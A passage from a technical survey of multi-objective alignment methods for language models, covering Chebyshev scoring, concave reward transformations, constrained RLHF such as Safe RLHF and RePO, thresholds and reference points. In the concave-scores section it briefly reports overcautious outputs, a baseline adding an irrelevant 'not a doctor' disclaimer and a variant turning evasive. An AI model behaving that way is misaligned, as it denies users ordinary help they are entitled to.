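- Minimising the score over all strictly positive weights gives exactly the weakly Pareto-optimal policies. If the minimiser for some weight vector is unique, it is Pareto-optimal (Proposition 4.7).
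- Some subset of the weight vectors gives exactly the Pareto-optimal policies, and for each vector in this subset all the minimisers have the same average rewards (Proposition 4.8).

The second result is the useful one in practice, because a weighted sum can't single out one of several tied policies on a flat face. With a suitable Chebyshev weight vector, all the minimisers give the user the same averages, so finding any one of them is enough.

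Their example has two actions with rewards of (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). As with A and C, a weighted sum has no setting that reliably gives a 70:30 mixture. Now take (0.8, 0.8) as the ideal point. If the policy picks the second action with probability *p*, its shortfalls are 0.6(1 − *p*) and 0.6*p*. With weight *w* on the first reward, the weighted shortfalls are equal when

*w*(1 − *p*) = (1 − *w*)*p*, or *p* = *w*.

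A weight of 0.7 therefore gives the second action 70% of the time. People often misread "0.7 thoroughness" as "70% thorough", which would be nearly right for this straight front and this ideal point.

Qiu and colleagues also give an algorithm that alternates between moving weight to the objective that lags and improving the policy for the current weights. It uses the fact that the largest of several numbers equals their highest weighted average. The number of trial runs it needs to get within ε of the best score grows roughly as 1/ε². A variant explores the environment once and can then compute a policy for any weight vector without further trials. But these algorithms rely on random mixtures of policies, so they improve control but not coverage. Qiu and colleagues leave an efficient method for deterministic policies as an open question.

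For problems with finitely many states and actions, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) prove in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* that, with the smooth score, each strictly positive weight vector has exactly one best vector of average rewards. They also prove that this best vector changes continuously with the weights, and at a bounded rate as long as no weight gets too close to zero.

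The running example shows how fast that movement can be. If the model randomises between A and C, and the ideal point is (1, 1), setting the derivative of the smooth score to zero gives

probability of A = *w* + μ log(*w*/(1 − *w*)),

cut off at 0 and 1. When μ is close to zero, the probability equals the weight. When μ is 0.1, the share of essays goes from 0% to 100% between weights of 0.16 and 0.84, which still leaves a comfortable slider. When μ is 1, all the change happens between 0.40 and 0.60. As μ grows further, the slider approaches the sudden jump of a weighted sum. The same parameter that steadies training thus also decides how usable the slider is.

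Kubo and colleagues built a deep learning version and compared it with recent methods on eight standard tasks. It had the best average rank on hypervolume.

### Experiments in reinforcement learning

Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé brought the Chebyshev score into reinforcement learning in 2013. Their agent estimates every reward separately for each action and chooses the action whose largest shortfall from the ideal point is smallest. It did better than agents that used weighted sums. In tasks with several steps, however, the method compares the ideal point with only the rewards still to come and ignores those already collected. This can lead to the wrong choice, as Peng and colleagues' example of the two totals shows.

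Shah and Jeewa (2025) tested both weighted sums and Chebyshev scoring, and found that both often lost good solutions found during learning. How well each method did depended on the environment and the shape of its front, and weights that covered the whole front were hard to find. So an agent may fail to learn a point even if the right weights for it exist.

Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, report a whole series of failures with nonlinear scores in PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard training algorithm. PPO estimates how much a change to the policy would improve the reward, and it limits each update by ignoring further gains once an action's probability has changed by about 20%. The variants that failed were:

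- a smooth maximum of the objectives' estimated improvements, which destabilised training when it was sharp and behaved like a weighted sum when it wasn't;
- a bonus that pulled the policy towards the best solutions found so far;
- weights inversely proportional to each objective's margin over a worst-case level, which magnified errors in the estimated margins;
- a hybrid that used the nonlinear score only when PPO's limit wasn't active.

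Each time, Ambadkar and colleagues blame the nonlinear score for changing the size of updates from one batch of data to the next, when PPO's limit suits updates of a certain size. The explanation is plausible, but they give no numbers for these runs.

The smooth maximum is also a poor test of Chebyshev scoring. It combines estimated improvements over the current policy, and at the start of each update these average about zero for every objective, so the score doesn't show which objective is furthest from its ideal. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026) also build on PPO in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, but they measure the shortfall in the returns themselves. They still found a fixed μ hard to tune, because the scale of the returns changes as the robot learns. Their method raises μ when the objectives' gradients conflict and lowers it when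 they agree.

Ambadkar and colleagues got their best results by keeping the weighted sum and optimising it better. Their method applies PPO's limit to each objective separately before multiplying by the weights. On a simulated humanoid that trades speed against energy, this raised the hypervolume from 150,000 to 380,000. A developer whose slider works badly should therefore check how well the model maximises the weighted sum before switching to another scoring method. They acknowledge, however, that their method would still find only the extreme treasures in Deep Sea Treasure.

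### Proteins, image classifiers and chat models

The strongest result with a language model comes from protein design. *Pareto-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning via Smooth Tchebysheff Scalarization* (Bhatnagar, Groth and Madani, 2026) presents STOMP, a method for training language models that write protein sequences. A protein may need to be both highly active and specific to one target, and improving one property can harm the other. STOMP standardises each reward by its observed distribution and applies the smooth Chebyshev score to the training objectives, not to each sequence's rewards. Across three models and three laboratory datasets, it had the highest hypervolume in eight of nine settings.

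That is a consistent advantage, but a higher hypervolume doesn't prove that STOMP filled a dent. Random mixtures of sequences can in principle fill dents in the average rewards anyway, so better optimisation is probably part of the explanation. Yin and Shen's *ST-PARM* uses the smooth score differently, in a small reward model that steers a frozen protein model towards trade-offs the user sets.

*Pareto Merging* (Chen and Kwok, 2024) combines several image classifiers into one model that takes a weight vector. It adds a small module, about 0.5% of the original parameters, that changes with the weights, and trains it with the smooth Chebyshev score. One version trains on unlabelled images and uses the uncertainty of the model's predictions on each task as the loss. With eight tasks, this version raised average accuracy from 80.1% to 84.9% at equal weights, and to 85.5% when the weights favoured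 the task under test. Another version, which needs no data, raised accuracy at equal weights from 69.1% to 69.2%.

These gains are hard to attribute to the scoring rule. Chen and Kwok vary the module's size and structure in their ablations but never replace the Chebyshev score with a weighted sum. In the version without data, each loss is the squared distance between the merged model's parameters and those of one specialist. These losses are convex, so if the parameters could vary freely, weighted sums would already reach every trade-off.

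Chen and Kwok leave language models to future work, and there is very little other evidence on chat models. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Multi-Objective Optimization Methods for LLMs*, a Stanford student project, Nair, Singh and Tran tried Chebyshev scoring when fine-tuning a language model. Their examples didn't give a strong enough reward signal, and they suggest using more data or a different scoring rule. The test is too small to be strong evidence for or against Chebyshev scoring.

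### Concave scores for single answers

A less extreme alternative to the maximum is to apply a concave function to each score before adding, so that an increase counts for more when the score is low than when it is high. The square root, which made B win at equal weights, is one such function.

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, take their function from economics. The Inada conditions describe someone for whom a slice of bread is worth a great deal when they are starving and almost nothing when they have plenty. Their transformation has a threshold τ, a slope *b* for scores below it and a curvature *a* for scores above it:

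*T*(*r*) = *b*(*r* − τ) if *r* ≤ τ,

*T*(*r*) = [(*r* − τ + 1)^(1 − *a*) − 1]/(1 − *a*) if *r* > τ.

When *a* is 1, the second line becomes log(*r* − τ + 1). Suppose one answer scores 3 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, and another scores 1 for both, so their sums are equal. If the function is applied only to harmlessness, with τ = 0, *b* = 2 and *a* = 1, the totals become 1 and 1.69, so the balanced answer scores higher.

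They trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with these settings, selected by a search on validation data, and compared it with a model trained on the plain sum. A larger Gemma model judged the answers. The table gives the win rate against the plain sum, excluding ties.

| Transformation of harmlessness | Harmlessness wins | Ties | Helpfulness wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full (*b* = 2, *a* = 1) | 75% | 55% | 52% | 19% |
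| No extra penalty (*b* = 1, *a* = 1) | 88% | 82% | 7% | 45% |
| No flattening (*b* = 2, *a* = 0) | 65% | 52% | 60% | 16% |

The full version won on harmlessness for 34% of prompts, lost for 11%, and tied on the rest. It was about even on helpfulness. Most of the benefit seems to come from doubling the penalty below the threshold, since the version without flattening had almost the same win rate averaged over the two qualities.

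The model in the middle row became much more evasive and lost nearly every decided comparison on helpfulness, even though flattening the harmlessness reward above zero should reduce its incentive to be harmless. That suggests unstable training as much as an effect of the formula. The plain-sum model was also a weak baseline. For example, it answered a question about hot dog toppings with pleasantries and a disclaimer that it wasn't a doctor.

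The experiment didn't test a weighted sum with more weight on harmlessness, which is the comparison that matters most here. Maura-Rivero and colleagues tuned the three parameters of their transformation but left the plain sum at equal weights. The transformation improved on that sum, but a different weight might have done as well.

The concave transformation that Wang, Nagpal and colleagues proposed in 2024, which favoured the balanced answer in their example, is the log-sigmoid:

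*T*(*r*) = log σ(*r* − *r*_ref).

Here *r*_ref is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt, and σ(*r* − *r*_ref) is the Bradley–Terry probability that a labeller prefers the answer to the reference. The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product of these probabilities. If the judgements are independent, that product is the probability that the answer wins on every quality. An answer that wins 95% of the time on thoroughness and 30% on brevity has a product of 0.29, and one that wins 60% of the time on both has 0.36. Summing *r* − *r*_ref directly gives the first answer the higher score, 2.1 against 0.8.

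Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider a fixed threshold more principled and easier to scale than one that depends on the prompt. But Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so a threshold of 0 can be strict on one prompt and lenient on another. Subtracting the reference answer's score avoids this.

### How much curvature is enough?

A fixed concave function reaches only some of the points that weights miss. With square roots, A and C each total 1 before weighting, and a paragraph that scores *x* on both qualities totals 2√*x*. That paragraph wins at equal weights if *x* is above 0.25, so B can be reached but a paragraph scoring (0.2, 0.2) cannot.

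The *p*-norm makes the curvature adjustable. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, score an answer by

(Σ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ^*p*)^(1/*p*), with *p* ≤ 1.

The weighted power mean equals the weighted sum at *p* = 1. It approaches a weighted product as *p* approaches 0, and the lowest score as *p* approaches negative infinity. At equal weights and positive *p*, A and C score 2^(−1/*p*) and B scores 0.4, so B wins once *p* is below about 0.76. The paragraph at (0.2, 0.2) beats A and C only when *p* is below about 0.43.

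Lowering *p* also makes the weights matter less. At the limit, the rule picks an answer scoring (0.4, 0.6) over one scoring (0.6, 0.3) for any positive weights, so moving the slider has no effect. The Chebyshev score avoids this because it multiplies each shortfall by its weight before taking the maximum.

Xiong and Singh define their score for single answers but optimise it on average rewards, after subtracting the KL penalty from each average. They turn the problem into a series of weighted sums, and can solve each one by multiplying the specialist models' predictions, as Shi and colleagues do. Users could then change *p* with almost no retraining. But because the method scores penalised averages, the 16% ceiling on B still applies, so the method doesn't help the third user.

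### What a curved score costs

Developers must choose an ideal point, and a poor choice can change which option wins at given weights. If they overestimate the best thoroughness score and set the ideal at (1.5, 1), B's largest weighted shortfall at equal weights rises to 0.55, and A wins with 0.5. If they set the ideal very high to be safe, at (10, 10), B still wins, but only when the thoroughness weight is between 0.49 and 0.51.

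The true maximum of each objective is usually unknown during training, so Murillo-González and colleagues rescale every return by the lowest and highest values seen so far and keep the ideal point fixed just above 1. Whenever the model sets a new record on one objective, the scale changes, and the same weight vector corresponds to a different trade-off.

Noise is a particular problem for balanced answers. Suppose the scorer's errors on thoroughness and brevity are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1. B's shortfalls are both 0.6, but the larger of the two measured values averages 0.66, because the maximum takes whichever error is worse. A's shortfalls are 0 and 1, and its larger measured value still averages 1. This bias puts balanced answers at a disadvantage, even though the Chebyshev score is meant to find them. The bias is too small to change the result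 here, but it could when the options are closer together.

Curved scores also have more settings. With five qualities, a weighted sum has four free weights. The smooth Chebyshev score adds five ideal levels and μ, for a total of ten settings, and a score that applies an Inada transformation to every quality has 19. Few users would want to set all of these, so the developer would set most of them and would again be deciding trade-offs for the user.

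The *p*-norm needs only one extra number, and a developer could get it from a single question. Suppose a user likes A and C equally. The developer asks what score *x* a paragraph would need on both qualities to be just as good. The answer gives

*p* = log 2 / log(1/*x*),

so a user who says 0.25 has a *p* of 0.5. The third user would say that any usable paragraph beats the extremes, which shows only that their *p* is zero or lower. The question also depends on where the scales start. If a reward model adds 1 to every score, A becomes (2, 1) and B becomes (1.4, 1.4). Under the product rule, A then beats B by 2 to 1.96, although nothing about the answers has changed.

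## When should a must-have be a minimum level instead of a weight?

People often screen options with cut-offs, and a developer can build a cut-off into the objective directly. The model then maximises one quality while the others only have to reach a minimum:

maximise thoroughness, subject to brevity ≥ 0.3.

If the model must give one fixed answer, this rule selects paragraph B, which no set of weights can select. Essay A fails the minimum, and the single line C passes but has no thoroughness. Any minimum above 0 and up to 0.4 gives the same result.

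The same approach can reach every Pareto-optimal point, whatever the shape of the front. If the minimums equal such a point P's levels on every quality but one, no option that meets them can score higher than P on the remaining quality, because it would then dominate P.

### The weight behind a minimum

If the model may randomise, the best policy for a brevity minimum of 0.3 gives A 70% of the time and C 30% of the time, for an average of (0.7, 0.3). To find it, an optimiser can replace the minimum with a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and maximise

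thoroughness + λ × (brevity − 0.3).

Dividing by 1 + λ turns this into a weighted sum, with a weight of 1/(1 + λ) on thoroughness and λ/(1 + λ) on brevity. On a convex front, if some policy can exceed the minimum, there is a multiplier λ for which the constrained optimum also maximises this sum. λ comes from the slope of the line that touches the front at that optimum. Here λ is 1, so the weights are equal and every mixture of A and C ties, but only one mixture has an average brevity of exactly 0.3.

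The multiplier depends on the prompts. Suppose the next batch is easier, and the single line scores 0.5 on thoroughness instead of 0. The minimum still produces 70% essays, but λ falls to 0.5 and the matching weight on thoroughness rises to 0.67. If the developer had kept equal weights, the model would write the single line every time.

The multiplier λ also depends on the reference model. Suppose the scores are the original ones, only A and C are available, and the KL penalty has β = 1. If the reference model gives each answer half the probability, λ has to be 0.15 to produce 30% single lines. If the reference model writes essays 90% of the time, λ has to be 2.35. A developer who updated the reference model but kept the old multiplier would get an average brevity of 0.05, although the user still wanted 0.3.

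### The duality gap

Multipliers can fail if the model must give one fixed answer. The penalised sum favours A when λ is below 1 and C when λ is above 1. Training that raises λ when brevity is too low and lowers it when brevity is too high would alternate between A and C without reaching B.

The duality gap measures this failure. For each λ, the highest value of the penalised sum is an upper limit on the thoroughness of any answer that meets the minimum. The lowest such limit is 0.7, at λ = 1, but the best fixed answer that meets the minimum, B, has a thoroughness of 0.4. The gap is therefore 0.3, which equals the average thoroughness the model would gain by randomising.

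For language models, the gap depends on how well the network can represent such mixtures. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains models to translate questions into database queries, bounds the gap by the network's error in representing arbitrary policies, so there is no gap if that error is zero.

### On average or every time?

Requiring a minimum on average is different from requiring it on every answer. The table shows how four policies do against a minimum of 0.3 on both qualities.

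| Policy | Average scores | Passes on average | Answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | (0.40, 0.40) | Yes | 100% |
| Equal chances of A, B and C | (0.47, 0.47) | Yes | 33% |
| Trained on equal weights, β = 0.1 | (0.48, 0.48) | Yes | 16% |
| Fair coin between A and C | (0.50, 0.50) | Yes | 0% |

Only "always B" passes both tests, and the policies with higher averages produce fewer acceptable answers. Raising the minimum average can therefore hurt the third user, who needs every answer to be usable.

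The Multi-Human-Value Alignment Palette (2024) sets a minimum on the average of every quality. Among the policies that meet all the minimums, it looks for the one closest to the reference model. If the reference model gives A, B and C equal chances, it already meets minimums of 0.3 on both qualities, so the method changes nothing. Raising both minimums to 0.48 reduces the probability of B, the paragraph, from 33% to 20%, because B pulls the averages down.

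Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the same problem "safety compensation". In their example, a model's answers to two prompts have harm scores of −10 and 5, where anything above 0 is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model counts as safe even though the second answer is unsafe.

### Methods that limit the average

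Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) developed *Safe RLHF*, the best-known constrained method for language models. They wanted to maximise helpfulness while keeping the harm cost of every answer at or below zero, but they found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning and limited the average cost instead.

The crowdworkers ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. Comparisons alone don't determine where the cost model's zero lies, so the model is also trained on the safety labels, which place zero at the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. The algorithm then alternates between improving the language model at the current multiplier and adjusting the multiplier. The multiplier rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

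After three rounds, people judged 2.45% of the model's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, down from 53.08% for the original Alpaca-7B. The drop was partly due to new training prompts, which researchers wrote from the second round onwards to expose weaknesses. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights sacrificed one quality for the other, and even weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the moving multiplier. But the weights were far apart, so a value between them might have done as well. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the right weight is hard to guess than that no such weight exists.

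Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, avoid the alternation by finding the multiplier before training. They ask the model to beat the reference model's average safety score by a margin *b*. Let *r* be helpfulness and *h* the safety score minus the level required. The right multiplier minimises

*D*(λ) = β × E over prompts of log E over reference answers of exp((*r* + λ*h*)/β).

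The slope of *D* is the average surplus over the required level, so the model meets the requirement exactly where *D* is lowest, unless λ is 0 and the requirement isn't binding. The developer samples answers from the reference model once, scores them, uses this fixed dataset to find λ, and then trains once on *r* plus λ times the safety score.

Huang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and computed multipliers for eight margins. The safety gains they predicted closely matched those of the trained models. The same samples work for many margins, so a developer could let users state a minimum and convert it into a weight vector for an existing steerable model. That model's β would also have to be divided by 1 + λ. Using a margin also removes any constant that the scorer adds to all answers to a prompt.

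Later methods mostly enforce an average limit with less computation or more reliably. Du, Kong and Srikant's *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) needs to train only two models, where some earlier methods need three. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model frozen and makes the trade-off as the model generates text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and adds a guarantee that holds with a chosen probability. This is the probability that the model as a whole meets the limit, and a model that meets it can still give a bad answer.

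### Good enough, one token at a time

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) takes its approach from Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, in which people pursue their main goal and accept anything good enough on the rest. Its method, SITAlign, needs no training of its own and applies the minimum during writing:

1. The model proposes ten candidates for the next token.
2. Another model continues the text from each candidate, and reward models score the results.
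3. The algorithm estimates the multipliers with a quick approximation, because solving for them exactly at every token would take too long.
4. It raises or lowers each candidate's probability according to the weighted scores and picks the next token.

The constraint applies to an average over possible next tokens and continuations. This comes closer to constraining a single answer than an average over prompts would, but the finished answer can still fall below the minimum. Because the multipliers are approximate, even the average may fall below it.

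The minimum harmlessness score of −12 came from a small experiment. The scorer rated answers between −36 and 0, and GPT-4 judged more than 90% of those rated at least −12 to be harmless, so an answer can meet the minimum and still be harmful.

With that minimum, SITAlign scored higher on helpfulness than Shi and colleagues' method of multiplying specialists' predictions. The share of its answers that GPT-4 scored as at least as helpful as the baseline's was 22.3% higher. But Shi and colleagues' method did better on harmlessness, so the two may have been at different points on the same trade-off. The experiment doesn't show whether a lower weight on harmlessness would have closed the gap. In a further test, higher minimums made answers less helpful, while the gain in harmlessness levelled off. A minimum can stop the model from giving up helpfulness for such small gains in harmlessness.

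### Methods that limit single answers

To enforce a minimum on every answer, a developer can penalise each answer's shortfall and ignore any surplus. Peng, Guo and colleagues do this in RePO, which maximises

*R* − λ × max(*C*, 0),

where *R* is helpfulness and *C* is the harm cost. Safe answers can no longer compensate for unsafe ones, because a cost of −10 counts the same as a cost of 0. During training, the algorithm rewards safe answers only for helpfulness and penalises unsafe ones for their cost as well. The multiplier grows as long as any unsafe answers remain, up to a cap.

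Ordinary multipliers are unreliable here because they need a policy that beats the limit with room to spare, and none exists because the average shortfall can't be less than zero. In the running example, suppose the developer maximises thoroughness but subtracts λ per unit of shortfall below 0.3 on either quality, starting from a uniform reference model with β at 0.1. A and B are equally likely when λ is 2. The probability of B rises to 95% when λ is 3 and 99.8% when λ is 4, but it never reaches 100%. A limit on a quality's average can't make B this likely, because it amounts to a weighted sum, and no weighted sum gives B more than 16% here.

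The table shows RePO's results beside those of Safe RLHF. The cost model's safety boundary is at 0.

| Starting model | Method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
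| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Safe RLHF's Llama model easily meets its limit on average cost, yet almost a quarter of its answers are unsafe by the same cost model. RePO aims to make every answer safe and produces fewer unsafe answers, but not zero. Its average cost is also lower, so some of its advantage may come from a stronger penalty overall. Comparing the two methods at equal average cost would show how much RePO's new penalty rule contributes.

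Other recent methods make different promises about single answers:

- Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, keep track of the safety limit as the model writes. They aim for safe answers with a probability approaching one, which is the strongest promise here.
- *Every Sample Counts* (2026) sets a limit for each training example. When teaching a model to call tools, for instance, it requires a minimum probability for the correct action and a maximum for each wrong one. This says nothing directly about the scores of answers to new prompts.
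- Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole distribution of costs with a reference policy's. At every cost level, the new model should exceed that level no more often than the reference does. This protects against rare disasters better than an average does, but it still allows bad answers if the reference model gives them.
- *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) uses chance constraints, which cap the probability of breaking a limit. For the third user, the cap might be one unusable answer in a hundred.

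### Ranking the minimums

When several minimums conflict, a model needs an order of priority among them. Thresholded lexicographic ordering compares options one quality at a time, in order of importance, with a threshold for every quality except the last. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) defines any score above its threshold as equal to the threshold, so two options that both reach it tie, and the next quality decides between them.

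When brevity comes first with a threshold of 0.3, A scores 0 while B and C both count as 0.3, so B wins because it is more thorough than C. If no option reached 0.3, the model would pick the briefest one under this rule, whereas a strict minimum would leave it with nothing to choose.

The ordering is easy to apply to a list of finished answers but hard to learn in tasks with several steps. Tercan and Prabhu describe a maze in which the agent must first reach a goal, which it is rewarded for only on arrival, and then, if possible, avoid bad tiles. If the reward is discounted for each step of delay, earlier moves are all worth less than the threshold, so the agent pursues only the goal and ignores the tiles. Without discounting, every move seems to meet the threshold, so the agent has no incentive to arrive. Their method, which improves one objective at a time while protecting those already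 satisfied, solved this type of maze in four of ten runs.

Chance can also lead the standard algorithm to a worse policy. In Ding and colleagues' delivery task, which requires a success rate of at least 88%, the best policy takes the risky route out and the safe route back. It succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units of time on average. The standard algorithm found this policy in only one of 20 runs. In 13 runs it chose the safe route out and the risky route back, which is equally reliable but takes 19.9 units on average.

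The agent chooses its return route without counting the runs that failed on the way out, so the risky return's 90% looks good enough. Noise can also make a failing policy look acceptable, since a small error is enough near the threshold. Two runs ended with a policy that succeeds only 85% of the time. When Ding and colleagues reduced the noise by gradually lowering the learning rate, all 20 runs settled on the slower policy, so noise wasn't the main cause.

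Penalising failures as soon as they happened, together with the falling learning rate, produced the best policy in all 20 runs. But with a constant learning rate, the same reward design failed in every run once the researchers added one more stop to the route. These problems don't arise for a language model that gives one answer and receives one set of scores, but they may for an assistant that carries out a long task for the user.

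### Where minimums go wrong

A minimum can be impossible to meet, whereas a weighted sum always selects something. None of A, B and C reaches 0.5 on both qualities. The coin does on average, but no policy averages 0.6 on both. If a developer requires 0.6 anyway, the multipliers grow without limit. A minimum on every answer can also be reasonable for most prompts but impossible for one. The system then needs a fallback, such as ranked thresholds or telling the user which minimum it couldn't meet.

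Brevity above a minimum level earns no credit. If the minimum is 0.3, an answer scoring (0.41, 0.3) on thoroughness and brevity beats one scoring (0.4, 0.9), although most people would give up 0.01 of thoroughness for that much brevity. An answer scoring (0.9, 0.29) also loses to one scoring (0.35, 0.3), because it misses the minimum by 0.01. This is right for an allergy, but probably wrong for length. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) combines the two approaches by setting minimums on the average of some rewards and letting the user weight the rest. A developer could also give brevity both a minimum and a weight, so that extra brevity still counts.

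Maximising one quality pushes the others down towards their minimums, where a small scoring error can change whether an answer passes. Suppose the scorer's errors on each quality are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 0.1. B then passes both minimums of 0.3 only 71% of the time. If the developer raises the passing score to 0.46, an answer that scores exactly 0.46 on a quality has only about a 5% chance of its true quality being below 0.3, but B now passes on both qualities less than 10% of the time. When the limit applies only to an average, errors partly cancel, and Huang and colleagues prove that any shortfall is at most proportional to the safety model's typical error.

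Real scorers make many such errors. The cost model in Safe RLHF classified 95.6% of test answers correctly in the first round, but only about 85% in the next two. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) addresses the related difficulty of keeping every policy tried during training within the limits when the distance to those limits has to be estimated from people's safety judgements.

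Users may not know what minimum to set. Few could say whether a harmlessness score of −12 is acceptable. Ding (2022) notes in *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* that setting a threshold requires some idea of the range each score can take, and suggests learning that range from earlier runs with weighted sums. Another option is a slack, which sets the limit relative to the best available result. Tercan and Prabhu give the example of a traveller who accepts a trip at most 20% slower than the fastest one. Similarly, a user could ask for the shortest answer that is at most 20% less thorough than the most thorough one available.

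For some qualities, people already have a number in mind. "At most 200 words" is a limit on every answer, and a program can check it without a reward model. For other qualities, a developer could show the user answers in order of score and ask where they stop being acceptable. The developer can then use the multiplier to show the user how much raising that minimum would lower the other scores. In the first example with randomised answers, the multiplier is 1, so raising the brevity minimum from 0.3 to 0.4 would lower average thoroughness by 0.1.

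## Can a user name target levels instead of weights?

A user who wants about seven facts in 200 words can say so without knowing how many words a fact is worth. A set of target levels like this is called a reference point. Unlike a minimum level, a reference point doesn't rule anything out, because the system may fall short of it or go beyond it.

### Moving a target

The best-known way to use such a target is Andrzej Wierzbicki's reference point method from 1982, which Miettinen and Hakanen (2017) describe in *Why Use Interactive Multi-Objective Optimization in Chemical Process Design?* The user names a target, the system returns a Pareto-optimal option, and the user revises the target until they are satisfied. An achievement function picks the option. For scores that should be high, it is

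min over *i* of *s*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ) + ρ Σ *s*ᵢ*r*ᵢ,

where *r* is an option's reward vector, *q* is the target, and the option with the highest value wins. The fixed numbers *s*ᵢ put the scores on a common scale, and ρ is a small positive number that breaks ties in favour of undominated options. The formula resembles the Chebyshev score, but the user moves the target instead of the weights.

Suppose a user sets a target of 0.5 for both thoroughness and brevity. The essay A falls 0.5 short on brevity, the single line C falls 0.5 short on thoroughness, and the paragraph B falls only 0.1 short on each, so the system shows B. It also shifts the target for one quality at a time and shows the results. Small shifts still give B, but raising the thoroughness target to 1 gives A, and raising the brevity target to 1 gives C. An exam candidate who sees all three might revise the target to (0.9, 0.1),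 which selects A.

Targets that are too low or too high cause no trouble here. If the user asks for (0.2, 0.2), B exceeds the target by 0.2 and the rambling paragraph D by only 0.1, so B wins. A rule that picked the option nearest the target would return D. If the user asks for (0.9, 0.9), B still wins, because it falls short by 0.5 and the extremes by 0.9. B wins whenever the two target levels differ by less than 0.4. With two qualities, a target gives the user one effective control, as a weight does, but a target can select B. The user can also compare the result with what they asked for.

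Miettinen and Hakanen argue that weights are too indirect for this kind of control. They mention an example in which someone uses weights on five criteria to choose a spouse from three candidates, and ends up with the candidate who is worst on the most heavily weighted criterion.

In a method called NIMBUS, the user looks at the current option and says which qualities should improve, which are fine and which may get worse. For example, a user might say, "Add more detail, and I don't mind if it's longer." People may stay close to the option they start from, so a family of methods called NAUTILUS starts from a poor point and improves every quality at once.

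### Writing levels into the prompt

A developer could apply the achievement function to a handful of drafts. Another approach is to train the model to write an answer at the requested levels. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, do this in four steps:

1. They train a model to predict human ratings of an answer on seven attributes, including quality, humour and toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 9.
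2. The rating model labels a large collection of existing answers.
3. They train a language model to reproduce each answer, given its prompt and its ratings.
4. The language model writes new answers with quality set to 9. The rating model labels them, and training continues with the ratings they actually received.

If such a model learned perfectly from A, B, C and D, it would write B whenever a user asked for (0.4, 0.4), which no weight vector can achieve. But it would also write D if the user asked for (0.3, 0.3), because it learns to match the requested levels and doesn't improve on a target that is too low.

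Errors in the ratings also limit what the model can learn. By Bayes' rule, the ideal model satisfies

P(answer | levels) ∝ P(levels | answer) × P(answer).

Suppose 60% of the training answers are D and 10% are B, and the rating model labels 80% of the Bs (0.4, 0.4) and mistakenly gives 20% of the Ds the same label. If A and C never receive this label, only 40% of the answers that carry it are B. When a user requests (0.4, 0.4), a model trained perfectly on these labels would write D more often than B. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that the original SteerLM doesn't explicitly make answers follow the requested levels. SteerLM 2.0 samples several answers and trains the language model towards the distribution that the rating model implies. This corrects the language model's errors but not the rating model's.

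### From weights to requested scores

In *Rewards-in-Context* (RiC), Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) put reward scores in the prompt instead of ratings. They score every training answer with several reward models, standardise the scores and write them to one decimal place. Few answers in their data score highly on two rewards at once, so they ask the trained model for the maximum on every reward but one and a random level on that one. They score the results, discard those below the 70th percentile on every reward, and train again.

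Users of RiC still enter weights, which a formula turns into requested scores. Let *z*ᵢ be the requested score as a fraction of the range in the training data, and *N* the number of rewards. Yang and colleagues compare three rules:

- linear: *z*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ
- *p* = 2: *z*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ / √(Σ*w*ⱼ²)
- *p* = ∞: *z*ᵢ = 1 if *w*ᵢ is at least 1/*N*, and *Nw*ᵢ otherwise.

| Weights | Linear request | Request with *p* = 2 | Request with *p* = ∞ |
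|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 1) |
| 0.7, 0.3 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.92, 0.39) | (1, 0.60) |
| 0.9, 0.1 | (0.90, 0.10) | (0.99, 0.11) | (1, 0.20) |

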